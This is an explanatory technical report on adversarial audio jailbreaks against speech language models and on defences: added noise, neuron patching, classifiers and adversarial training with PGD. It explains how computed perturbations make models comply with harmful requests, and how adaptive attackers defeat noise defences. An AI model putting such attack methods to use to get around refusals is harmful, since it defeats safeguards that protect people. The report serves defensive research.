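# Adversarial training as a defence for speech language models against adversarial audio

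## Speech language models, adversarial audio and adversarial training

A speech language model is a language model that takes spoken input and replies in text or synthetic speech. Companies already sell such models. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI offered outside developers a model that listens and speaks at the same time (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

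Adversarial audio is sound deliberately altered or chosen to make a model misbehave. The concern here is jailbreaks, in which the model answers a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. In adversarial training, one possible defence, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct response to the attacked inputs. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that research on attacks is mature, while research on defences in general is underdeveloped.

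### From sound wave to answer

In the older design for a talking assistant, called a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong baseline for many tasks. But a transcript omits the tone of voice that marks sarcasm, errors accumulate across the stages, and running the stages in sequence adds delay. A speech language model skips the transcript and gives the text model a representation derived from the sound itself.

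In 2025, Alexos, Peri and colleagues evaluated adversarial training at Amazon in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, using spoken test questions that averaged roughly 2.2 seconds. At 16 kHz, or 16,000 samples per second, a 2.2-second recording is a list of 35,200 numbers, each one the height of the sound wave at one instant.

*Voxtral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, gives enough figures for its open models to trace the clip through the whole system. The software measures the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands every 160 samples, producing a spectrogram with 220 columns. The audio encoder, a neural network of 640 million parameters based on the speech recogniser Whisper, turns those columns into 110 vectors, lists of numbers that represent short stretches of sound in their context. A small downsampling layer, or adapter, condenses every four vectors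 into one, which leaves 27 or 28. (Voxtral also pads each recording to a multiple of 30 seconds; these counts cover only the speech.) The vectors then enter the backbone, the text language model inside the system, which writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The downsampling layer is there because speech sequences are much longer than text. Half an hour of audio at the encoder's rate of 50 vectors a second would fill 90,000 positions in the backbone's input. Voxtral's rate of 12.5 vectors a second is a common choice, and the model in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) reaches the same rate in a different way. In the experiments of *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), every encoder worked best between 6.25 and 12.5 vectors a second. For one encoder, a rate of 25 cut the score on a test of audio understanding from 66.3 to 46.1.

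Other models arrange different components in the same way. Alexos and colleagues used a 24-layer encoder, a downsampling module made of two convolution blocks, and a FLAN-T5 text model with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters as the backbone. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes a generic design in which the adapter's output resembles the vectors of ordinary text tokens and sits next to the written prompt in the backbone's input. One exception is Gemma-4-12B, which has no audio encoder and which Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues studied in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026). It cuts the waveform into frames of 640 samples and projects each one straight into the backbone, so the 2.2-second question becomes 55 vectors that the backbone alone interprets.

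This path never produces a transcript, which is a problem for defences designed for text. Suppose a developer adds a separate speech recogniser and runs a safety filter on its transcript. If an attacker changes the sound but not the words, an accurate recogniser produces the same transcript for the clean and altered recordings. The filter therefore cannot detect the tampering, even though the tampering still shifts the vectors that the backbone receives.

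A text filter can still block a plainly worded harmful question, so Alexos and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that text-based defences do not extend to adversarial audio. But the attacker need not start from a harmful question. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other methods, one that embeds a harmful payload in innocent audio, in which case the transcript contains very little that a filter could use.

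### Computed perturbations and changes of speech

Feng and colleagues sort audio jailbreaks into four layers according to where they intervene. For judging adversarial training, a coarser division is more useful.

Some attacks add a perturbation to the recording, a faint signal that an algorithm computes against a particular model. The words usually stay the same, and a listener may notice nothing. Other attacks change the speech itself. The attacker rewords the request as fiction or role-play, hides it among harmless questions, or has a different voice say it in another accent, mood or language. These changes don't require access to the model's internals. An attacker can make them with speech synthesis software and keep sampling voices and accents until one works.

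Reverberation, compression and changes of pitch or speed blur the division, because they leave the words unchanged but are not optimised against a model. The division still reflects a difference in the size of the change. A computed perturbation alters each sample of the recording slightly, whereas a second speaker reading the same sentence produces completely different samples. Learning to withstand every tiny change to a recording therefore appears to teach a model nothing about the second speaker, but only experiments can show whether the protection carries over.

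### Why a tiny change can matter

It may seem odd that a change too faint to notice could turn a refusal into compliance. A toy example shows how it can happen. Imagine a model much simpler than any real one. It multiplies each of the 35,200 samples by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and refuses the request if the total is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The samples lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker may move each by at most 0.001. The worst direction is easy to find: lower every sample that has a positive weight and raise every sample that has a negative one. Each move pushes the score down a little, and the pushes add up:

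fall in score = 0.001 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, their absolute values sum to 1,760 and the score falls by 1.76. A request that the model would have refused with a score of 1.0 now scores −0.76.

Random noise of the same loudness has almost no effect, because about half of its individual changes work against the attacker and the total nearly cancels. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be about 0.009, nearly 190 times smaller than the shift from a computed perturbation. A model can therefore be fairly stable under random noise and still fail on a computed perturbation that is no louder.

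This account comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy worked with images. They showed that even when the change to each input is capped, the combined effect grows with the number of inputs. A recording has a great many inputs. They also argued that real neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this linear sum, but that claim has held up less well. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted the assumption behind it by finding that networks are markedly less linear along attack directions than along random ones. The toy score shows how small changes can accumulate, but it does not predict how much a real model's output will change, and calculating the worst direction once is usually not enough to attack a real model.

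How loud is such a change? Researchers measure it with the signal-to-perturbation ratio, in decibels. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, compute it as

10 × log₁₀ (energy of the speech ÷ energy of the perturbation)

where the energy is the sum of the squared samples. Every 10 decibels multiply the ratio by ten, and a higher figure means quieter tampering. At 60 decibels the perturbation has a millionth of the speech's energy. At 10 decibels it has a tenth, which puts its samples at about a third of the size of the speech's own, and a listener would certainly hear it. In the toy example, if the speech samples have a typical size of 0.1, the perturbation sits at 40 decibels. For comparison, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, treat anything from 27 decibels upward as nearly imperceptible. Energy is only a rough guide to what people notice, because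 loud speech can mask a sound that would stand out in a pause.

### Who attacks, and how

Every step from waveform to answer is differentiable, so anyone who has the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows which way to move each of the 35,200 samples and how strongly the move would affect the answer. An attacker with this access is called a white-box attacker, and anyone can become one if the model's weights are downloadable. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. The attacker has to swap whole tokens, which makes the search slower and clumsier.

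An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can try a transfer attack, which means preparing the perturbation on a surrogate model and then playing it to the target. Peri and colleagues note that this works best when the two models share an architecture. A good surrogate is often easy to find. Nafez and colleagues point out that many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser such as Whisper on their own data and keep the result private. An attacker can then use the public original as the surrogate.

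An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it, with or without access to the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can search for adversarial audio with the defence switched on, while one who lacks them can build a surrogate model and apply the same defence to it, which is the case Nafez and colleagues examine. Defences should be judged against adaptive attacks because a developer cannot rely on attackers never learning how the system works.

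The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It improves a perturbation over many small steps. At each step the attacker runs the current recording through the model, measures the loss (here, how far the model is from giving the response the attacker wants), computes the gradient of that loss for every sample, and moves each sample a fixed distance in the direction that reduces it. In symbols:

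xₖ₊₁ = Π [ xₖ − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₖ, y) ) ]

xₖ is the recording after k steps, y is the response the attacker wants, L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π brings any sample that differs too much from the original recording back within the attacker's limit. If the attacker only wants to cause errors, as in attacks on speech recognition, y is the correct answer and the minus becomes a plus, so that the recording moves away from that answer.

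The number of steps, or iterations, and the step size together limit how much the attack can change the audio. For example, a hundred steps of 0.00001 cannot move any sample by more than 0.001. Peri and colleagues and Alexos and colleagues both left out the projection because they found that successful perturbations stayed very quiet without it. Researchers also usually use the number of iterations to measure the attack budget, the total effort an attacker is allowed.

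The case for using PGD as the standard test goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked image classifiers from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image, and the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture was about images, and they acknowledged that PGD could miss isolated, much worse perturbations.

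### Safety tuning and adversarial training

Developers normally teach a model to refuse through safety tuning, in which they train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The recordings are unaltered, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests as people or speech synthesisers would say them. Safety tuning doesn't prepare the model for perturbations, which change a recording in ways that don't occur in ordinary speech.

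Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to the training examples would protect a network that reads handwritten digits. Under their one-step attack, the undefended network misread 89.4% of the digits, and two versions trained with random noise misread 86.2% and 90.4%. A version trained on attacked images, which were recomputed continually against the current state of the network, misread 17.9%. The toy score suggests that noise fails because it hardly ever comes near the worst direction, so the network is barely trained to withstand it.

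Mądry and colleagues turned the practice into a general formula, which is still the starting point for work on adversarial training. The developer looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches a set S of allowed perturbations for the δ that maximises the loss on an input x with correct response y. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce that worst-case loss. In practice the two alternate. PGD finds a damaging perturbation for the current model, the developer trains the model on the perturbed input paired with the correct response, and PGD is then run again on the updated model.

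The formula is appealing because if the worst loss over all perturbations in S is small, no attack from S can succeed. But this guarantee covers only perturbations in S, which in practice are small. It also assumes that the inner search finds the worst case, whereas PGD finds a perturbation with high loss, but not necessarily the highest. A model trained against a weak search may hold up well at first but fail against a stronger one.

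Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Each PGD iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so 30 iterations add about 30 of each to every attacked training example. Peri and colleagues dismissed the method in 2024 as too computationally demanding for large language models. A year later, several of the same researchers, with Alexos, applied it to speech by training on attacked harmful questions paired with refusals.

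Adversarial training gave only partial protection even in its original setting, image classification. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best network for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy, but their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, reached only 46%. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images. Those networks had to choose one label out of ten. Nafez and colleagues argue that speech recognition is harder to protect, because the model has to produce a long sequence of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of more than 50,000 in Whisper's case.

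## The 2024 Amazon study: attacks on undefended models and the effect of added noise

In May 2024, Peri and colleagues at Amazon released *SpeechGuard*, the first study to measure how easily a computed perturbation breaks a speech language model. Its text models date from 2022 and 2023, so its percentages do not describe current products, but later studies adopted its attack. It also tested random noise as a defence that takes less computation than adversarial training. The results differed greatly depending on whether the attacker knew about the defence.

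### Models, questions and judge

The team built its speech language models on two public text models, Flan-T5-XL with 3 billion parameters and Mistral-7B-Instruct with 7 billion. Neither had explicit safety training, so the team provided it using 160,000 pairs of synthetic spoken questions and written answers, about 150 hours of audio. The pairs mixed general instructions with safety examples. The team kept the audio encoder and the text model frozen and trained only the layers connecting them and some small matrices added to the text model, at most 66 million parameters in all.

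The team attacked four of these models. Two used Flan-T5, and one of these was first trained on speech recognition. The other two used Mistral, and the team had first tuned the backbone of one on written safety examples.

Peri and colleagues took their harmful questions from an existing list of 390, keeping the 180 that two leading chatbots both declined to answer. Fifteen people read them aloud. The set includes each question at two sampling rates, for a total of 360 recordings.

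The attack used PGD with a step size of 0.00001 and at most 100 iterations. It pushed the model to begin its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it, because a model that begins this way tends to go on to comply. The team checked the model's answer after each step and stopped the attack at the first harmful one.

The language model Claude 2.1 judged the answers. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant to the question. Relevance mattered because the models sometimes misheard questions. One model, asked about laundering money, explained lending. The judge made some errors, with an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) above 80% on 100 answers the researchers had labelled by hand.

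### Nearly every attack succeeded

| Model | Safe answers before any attack | Attack success rate | Average signal-to-perturbation ratio | Success of random noise (30 dB / 60 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no speech recognition training | 98.3% | 93.4% | 62 dB | 0.6% / 0.3% |
| Flan-T5 | 97.5% | 95.2% | 64 dB | 1.7% / 2.8% |
| Mistral | 81.4% | 96.6% | 68 dB | 3.4% / 2.7% |
| Mistral, safety-tuned backbone | 84.2% | 97.0% | 68 dB | 7.3% / 5.0% |

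The attack success rates cover only recordings that the model answered safely before the attack. After safety tuning, the Flan-T5 models gave almost no unsafe answers to unaltered speech, but the tuning made hardly any difference once the attacker could compute gradients. The perturbations were 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, with less than a millionth of its energy.

Random noise succeeded as an attack on fewer than 8% of the recordings for every model, even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, where the noise had a thousand times the energy it had at 60. The toy score in the previous section would lead one to expect this contrast with adversarial noise.

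The comparison slightly favours PGD, though. Random noise was tried three times per recording, while PGD ran for up to 100 iterations and needed only one harmful answer. If every try with noise had the same independent chance of success, the 0.6% success rate in three tries for the first Flan-T5 model would grow to about 18% in 100, far below PGD's 93.4%. For the last Mistral model, 7.3% would grow to about 92%, close to PGD's 97.0%. But PGD mostly broke the Mistral models within 20 iterations, and 20 tries with noise would give only about 40%. Luck over repeated tries therefore doesn't explain PGD's success, although it may have contributed a little.

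### Perturbations rarely worked elsewhere

Attackers without the model's weights did much worse. Peri and colleagues took recordings perturbed for one of their models and played them to the others. These transfer attacks succeeded between 0 and 6.0% of the time on the Flan-T5 models and between 6.6 and 19.5% of the time on the Mistral models. Some did no better than random noise. Recordings made on the second Flan-T5 model broke the safety-tuned Mistral model 6.6% of the time, while noise at 30 decibels broke it 7.3% of the time.

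All four models came from the same team and shared similar training data and methods, which should have helped the attacker. SpeechGPT, a public model from outside Amazon, was a more realistic target. Transferred perturbations succeeded against it on 6.3% or 10.4% of recordings, depending on the surrogate, while random noise succeeded on more than 20%. The noise attack was again allowed three attempts per recording, compared with one for the perturbations, but the result mostly suggests that SpeechGPT's refusals were already fragile.

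The team also tested whether a perturbation made for one question would work on a different question to the same model. They tried ten such perturbations per question and counted the attack as a success if any one of them worked, but it succeeded only 5 to 8% of the time. The perturbations were often the wrong length, so the researchers had to cut or repeat them. They suggested that an attack designed for reuse might do better.

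In this study, each perturbation was specific to one recording and one model. That is encouraging for a company that keeps its weights private, but it is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve, because nobody had optimised the perturbations to transfer. The attack also stopped as soon as it succeeded on the original model, so each perturbation was probably only just strong enough for that model, with no margin for a different one.

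### Adding noise to the input

The defence uses the same fragility. Before the recording reaches the model, the system adds random noise to it:

x′ = x + n

where x is the incoming recording, n is white noise drawn afresh, and the defender chooses how loud n should be. Peri and colleagues expected the encoder to cope with ordinary noise, which it had met in training, while the noise would drown out the carefully computed perturbation. They described the method as a simplified form of randomised smoothing. Full randomised smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which can give a mathematical guarantee for a classifier. Their version runs the model once and guarantees nothing.

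Adding noise appeared to stop most attacks. Without it, 90.3 to 93.9% of attacks succeeded in this round of tests, a few percentage points lower than in the main experiment. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 decibels, where the noise has about 1/250 of the energy of the speech, 0 to 2.5% succeeded. Much quieter noise, at 60 decibels, was nearly as effective, with 2.9 to 8.1% of attacks succeeding.

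That last result is odd because noise at 60 decibels is only slightly louder than the perturbations, so it can hardly drown them out. In the toy example, noise of about that loudness would shift the score by a few hundredths at most and leave a successful attack intact. Real networks evidently don't add up their inputs so simply, and a perturbation that works at one exact point may fail a tiny distance away. Stopping the search at the first success would make the attack even more fragile. Both explanations suggest the attacker could fix this by searching for a perturbation that still works after noise is added.

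### An attacker who knows about the noise

Peri and colleagues tried this on one model, the Flan-T5 version with speech recognition training, using noise at 24 decibels as the defence. The attacker ran PGD with the defence on and used a step size ten times larger because smaller steps rarely succeeded.

| Flan-T5 model | Attack success rate | Average signal-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.9% | 60 dB |
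| Noise at 24 dB, attacker unaware of it | 2.5% | – |
| Noise at 24 dB, adaptive attacker | 68.2% | 10 dB |

Both defended tests used the same noise. Only the attacker's knowledge changed, and the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 68.2%.

The researchers still considered the defence useful because the adaptive attacker succeeded less often than against the undefended model and needed a far louder perturbation. A drop from 60 to 10 decibels means the perturbation has 100,000 times more energy, which anyone listening would notice. If an attacker hides a command in a video that other people will play, the audible disturbance may give it away. But someone who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot is usually alone with it, so the loudness matters only if the service screens its audio for tampering.

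The 10-decibel perturbation may not be the quietest that would have worked, because the attack did not limit or penalise loudness. Taking the same number of steps in the same directions, but making each step ten times larger, produces a perturbation 20 decibels louder.

The 68.2% success rate is probably an underestimate too. About 60% of attacks on the defended model had succeeded after 50 iterations, so the rate was still rising when the team stopped at 100, and they acknowledged that a larger attack budget could raise it. They don't describe averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise, which is the usual way to test a randomised defence. They also didn't repeat the adaptive test on the Mistral models, which attacks had broken faster than Flan-T5 when the models were undefended.

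The noise also had a price for ordinary users. Peri and colleagues put 100 harmless spoken questions to three of the models and counted the helpful answers:

| Model | No noise | Noise at 60 dB | Noise at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral, safety-tuned backbone | 81 | 73 | 69 |

The researchers wrote in the main text that noise did not significantly affect helpfulness. That is hard to reconcile with a fall from 81 to 69, a loss of roughly one in seven helpful answers. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but all six noisy results are lower than the clean ones. The researchers reported no helpfulness figure for noise at 24 decibels, the level the adaptive attacker faced.

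### Repairing the model's internal signals

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), mostly at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, looked for a defence that would preserve more of the model's usefulness. In *SPIRIT*, they intervened inside the model and left the incoming recording unchanged. Feng and colleagues class both this method and Amazon's noise as training-free defences, because neither changes the model's weights.

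The researchers first attacked two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, with projected gradient descent (PGD). They used 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices and allowed up to 1,000 steps. The undefended models refused every request in clean speech, but the attack succeeded on 79.5% of recordings for Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% for LLaMA-Omni.

The defence rests on a hypothesis: an attack works through a limited set of neurons that react unusually strongly to the perturbation. To find them, the researchers ran the model on the attacked recording and on a clean version, and measured how much each neuron's output changed on average over the L positions in the sequence:

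ΔA = (1/L) × Σ | A(attacked) − A(clean) |

They ranked the neurons by this change and selected the top few percent. Then they tried three repairs: overwriting each selected neuron's output with its value from the clean version (activation patching), adding a constant to the output, and setting the output to zero. Patching worked best overall. The table gives their results on Qwen2-Audio for patching and some alternatives, including plain noise and a standard noise-reduction program.

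| Defence | Attacked recordings handled safely | Usefulness in audio chat (1–10) | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| White noise, mildest setting | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
| Noise reduction alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Patching 20% of backbone neurons | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.7% |
| Adding a constant to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 99.7% | 5.97 | 85.9% |

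The model in the last row had a word error rate of 85.9%, so it could barely recognise speech, yet it received the highest safety score in the table. The scoring program looked for set phrases such as "Sure" or "I cannot", so it could count a meaningless answer as a successful defence. Djanibekov and colleagues noted this weakness and therefore measured usefulness separately.

Patching was no safer than the publicly available noise reducer, but it was more useful, matching the undefended model in audio chat. However, the two figures in that row come from different set-ups. To measure safety, the researchers patched in values from the original, untampered recording. To measure usefulness, they used a noise-reduced copy of the incoming audio, as a real system would have to because it never has the original. The 99.1% is therefore the safety result with perfect information. It is still unclear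 how safe the practical version would be, and that version needs about three times the usual computation, plus the noise reduction.

SPIRIT was not tested against an adaptive attacker. Djanibekov and colleagues computed the perturbations on the undefended model and then played the finished recordings to the defended one, so their attacker had full access to the model's weights but no knowledge of the defence. They nevertheless wrote that their defences hold up against an attacker with white-box access, and that tests with weaker attackers were therefore unnecessary.

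The test can't show whether a defence would withstand an informed attacker. Plain white noise scored between 96 and 99%, about as well as noise did in the Amazon study before the adaptive attack. Patching might resist such an attacker better, and nobody has shown otherwise, but a score of 99% in this test is no evidence either way.

The noise reducer that practical patching depends on is also less reliable than the 99.2% figure suggests. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested attacks on another audio model against a noise reducer by the same developer. When the model received the original sound file, the reducer let 70% of the attacks through at full strength and stopped none at 75% strength or less, but it stopped every attack that had been through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Compressing the audio with a neural codec blocked almost all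 the attacks, but the researchers warned that an attacker who knew about any of these defences could design around it.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

Text models have had the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

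Research on audio has been slow to take this up. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents another defence that acts inside the model. A small classifier reads one of the middle layers and estimates whether the request is harmful. If the estimate is high enough, extra weights in the later layers push the model towards refusing. Across six models and three collections of jailbreak audio, unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when the researchers left the test collection out of training. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points. These tests improve on SPIRIT's by including kinds of attack that were not in the defence's training data. But the recordings were fixed in advance, and Liao and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks on the defence. An attacker with the weights could compute gradients through the classifier as well and look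 for audio that it rates as harmless.

Adversarial training makes this kind of oversight harder to commit. The protection is in the model's weights, so there is no separate filter or repair step to leave out, and running PGD on the trained model also attacks the defence. The test can still be too weak if the attacker gets too few iterations or the wrong step size.

In 2025, Peri and four other *SpeechGuard* researchers helped to develop a version of adversarial training for speech, a year after dismissing the method as impractical. Alexos and colleagues gave two reasons for moving on from defences that alter the input: they react only once an attack has arrived, and they can make the model less useful.

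## The 2025 Amazon method: training on attacked speech

Alexos and colleagues presented their method at the Interspeech conference in August 2025. Running an attack inside the training loop takes a lot of compute, so they attacked only a small set of harmful questions and updated only a small fraction of the model's weights. Most of the training involved no attacks.

### From speech recognition to attacked questions

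The audio encoder is a 24-layer Conformer, a network that uses convolutions to pick up local patterns in the sound and attention to relate distant parts of a recording. The researchers first trained the encoder and its Flan-T5 backbone to transcribe speech, using Librispeech, a public collection of read English, and then trained the model to answer spoken questions. The resulting model, which they called the base model, could follow spoken instructions but had no safety tuning, and it gave unsafe answers to roughly half of the harmful test questions even without an attack.

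Adversarial training came last and ran for 100 epochs (passes through a dataset). The epochs alternated between attacked harmful questions and benign data.

| Training | Data | Amount | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Recordings with transcripts | 960 hours, 280,000 clips | 26 |
| Question answering | Benign spoken questions with helpful answers | 150 hours, 160,000 clips | 200 |
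| Adversarial training, attacked half | Harmful spoken questions with refusals | 4 hours, 6,600 clips | about 50 |
| Adversarial training, benign half | Benign spoken questions with helpful answers | 25, 50 or 150 hours | about 50 |

The 50–50 split follows from the paper's description, in which one adversarial epoch alternates with one benign epoch. The researchers found that this worked marginally better than the few other arrangements they tried. The printed algorithm instead runs an adversarial epoch whenever the epoch number is divisible by a setting that they fixed at 1. Every whole number is divisible by 1, so the algorithm as printed would never train on the benign data.

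All the questions are synthetic speech. For the harmful ones, the team took written questions and refusals from four existing collections and used two speech synthesis programs to generate each question in 2 to 26 voices. The 6,600 clips therefore contain at most about 3,300 different questions, and possibly far fewer. The team kept another 66 synthetic clips for testing.

For comparison, they safety-tuned a second copy of the base model for 100 epochs on the same harmful questions without perturbation. If the description is accurate, this copy was trained on each harmful clip about twice as often as the adversarially trained one, so any advantage of adversarial training can't come from more refusal training. The comparison is less well controlled for harmless questions, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the safety-tuned copy also continued to train on them during those 100 epochs.

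### One harmful question, start to finish

The paper uses the question of how to rob a bank as its example. Suppose a synthetic voice asks this in a 2.2-second clip of 35,200 samples. The training set stores the clip with two written answers, one that agrees to help, with a sentence such as "Sure, I can help you with that", and one that refuses. The probabilities below are invented to show the mechanism.

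The cycle begins with the attack. The program keeps the model's weights fixed and measures the loss on the agreeing answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. If the probability is 1%, the loss is 4.6. The program computes how each of the 35,200 samples affects the loss and moves every sample by 0.001 in the direction that lowers it. It does this 30 times for the model with the 800-million-parameter backbone and 50 times for the one with 3 billion. If the agreeing answer ends up with a probability of 60%, for example, the loss is 0.5 and the attack has succeeded, at least in simulation.

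The program then keeps the altered recording fixed and switches the target answer to the refusal. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.6. The program computes how each trainable weight affects this loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, which makes the refusal a little more likely on this altered recording. In practice, it processes a batch of clips and averages their losses.

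After the remaining harmful clips, the model trains for an epoch on unaltered benign questions paired with helpful answers. Without these, it could reduce its loss most easily by refusing everything.

When the bank question comes up again, the program discards the old perturbation and computes a new one against the updated weights, so it attacks this clip about 50 times over the whole run. This repeated attack distinguishes adversarial training from training on a fixed collection of tampered recordings, because once the model resists one perturbation, the search has to find another.

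Adversarial training perturbs only harmful recordings, so the model could take a shortcut and learn to refuse anything that sounds tampered with. It evidently learned more than that, because the 3-billion-parameter version also answered every unaltered harmful test question safely. But Alexos and colleagues didn't report how the models respond to harmless questions with a perturbation added, which would show how much of the protection comes from recognising tampering.

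### An attacker and a developer with different targets

The two halves of the cycle can be written as

attack: find the δ that minimises L(θ, x + δ, agree)

training: change θ to reduce L(θ, x + δ, refuse)

where x is the recording, δ the perturbation, θ the model's weights and L the loss on the named answer. Both sides reduce a loss, but they reduce different ones.

The paper prints its overall objective differently:

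min over θ of the average of [ min over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, agree) ]

The formula includes the refusal only as part of the training data, and its loss contains only the agreeing answer. Taken literally, it would train the model to agree with harmful requests under attack. The step-by-step algorithm is the reliable version because it computes the weight update from the refusal.

In the classical formula of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker raises the same loss that the developer lowers. The Amazon version would be equivalent if a model could give only two answers, because making refusal less likely would make agreement more likely. But a language model can reply with anything. A perturbation that turned its reply into gibberish would greatly raise the loss on the refusal, yet be useless to someone who wants instructions. The Amazon method aims for an agreeing answer so that it uses its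 limited iterations on perturbations that are dangerous.

The change also weakens the formula, because even a perfect search would now find the perturbation that best elicits a particular kind of agreeing sentence, which need not be the one that most damages the refusal. A real attacker might get the model to comply after a different opening sentence, or without one. The training may well help against such attacks too, but the objective doesn't require it to.

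The method also does not define the set S of allowed perturbations, because the researchers left out the projection that would enforce a limit. Only the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation, so no sample can move by more than 0.03 during training of the smaller model or 0.05 for the larger. Alexos and colleagues describe the attack as barely perceivable, with the speech more than 50 decibels above the perturbation. That is hard to reconcile with a step size of 0.001, which is a hundred times the one in *SpeechGuard*. If samples run from −1 to 1 and the speech has a typical size of 0.1, a single step brings the ratio down to 40 decibels, and 30 steps that all push the same way would bring it to about 10. The 50-decibel figure probably describes attacks with smaller steps, and the models probably trained on louder perturbations than the description suggests.

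### What it cost

The researchers used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, both for adversarial training and for the safety-tuned comparison. LoRA leaves the original weights as they are and learns a compact correction to them:

W′ = W + (s / r) × B × A

W is one of the model's weight matrices, B is a matrix with r columns, A is a matrix with r rows, and s sets the strength of the correction. Alexos and colleagues used r = 16 and s = 10. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it has about 4.2 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536, or 1.6% as many. LoRA trains only B and A, which saves a lot of memory because training software stores several extra values for every weight it changes. The team trained on eight graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, which was modest hardware for 2025.

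LoRA doesn't reduce the computation the attack needs. To find out how each audio sample affects the answer, the program must carry the gradient back through the whole network to the waveform, including the layers that never change. It has to repeat this at every iteration, and the iterations can't run in parallel because each starts from the recording the previous one produced.

The hours of audio that the model processes give a rough measure of the extra computation. In one adversarial epoch, the smaller model processes the 4 hours of harmful speech 31 times, 30 for the attack and once for the weight update, or 124 hours in total. The larger model processes it 51 times, or 204 hours. The benign epoch that follows adds 150 hours. Without attacks, the model would process 154 hours of audio over the two epochs, so the attacks multiply the work by about 1.8 for the smaller model and 2.3 for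 the larger.

The increase is small because the harmful dataset is small. If the researchers had also attacked the benign questions, the multiplier would have been 31 or 51. By this count, adversarial training, including the benign epochs, processed about 13,700 hours of audio for the smaller model and 17,700 for the larger, compared with 30,000 hours for the earlier question-answering training. Using more harmful questions or longer attacks would reduce this advantage, because the computation for the attacked half grows in proportion to both.

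In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) found that adversarial training with only ten PGD steps took about 3.4 times as long as ordinary training. Their 7-billion-parameter model was in the style of Moshi, an open system that listens and speaks at the same time. Their training runs lasted about five days on 32 H100 processors, so at that scale the multiplier adds a lot of computing time.

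### What the training can promise

A short calculation shows what adversarial training does to a model. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at sample i, meaning how fast the loss changes as that sample moves. If an attacker may move each sample by at most e, and e is small, the most that sample i can add to the loss is e × |gᵢ|. Adding these up gives

worst loss ≈ L(x) + e × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

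This is the toy score from the start of the report, with gradients in place of fixed weights. Nafez and colleagues derive it for speech recognisers, in a form that also covers other ways of limiting the perturbation. Training on the worst loss is therefore, to a first approximation, the same as training on the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the model's total sensitivity to its input.

Suppose the absolute values of a clip's gradients add up to 1,760. With e at 0.001, the attacker can raise the loss by 1.76. If training cuts the sum to 440, a perturbation of the same size raises the loss by only 0.44. The attacker can still get the original effect by making e four times larger.

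The sum can't fall to zero in any useful model, because a model whose answer never changed with the sound would give the same reply to every question. Training also has to balance the penalty against the ordinary loss, so the optimiser stops reducing sensitivity where doing so would lose more correct answers than it would protect under attack. And training lowers only the average over the training clips, so the sum can still be large for a new question or voice.

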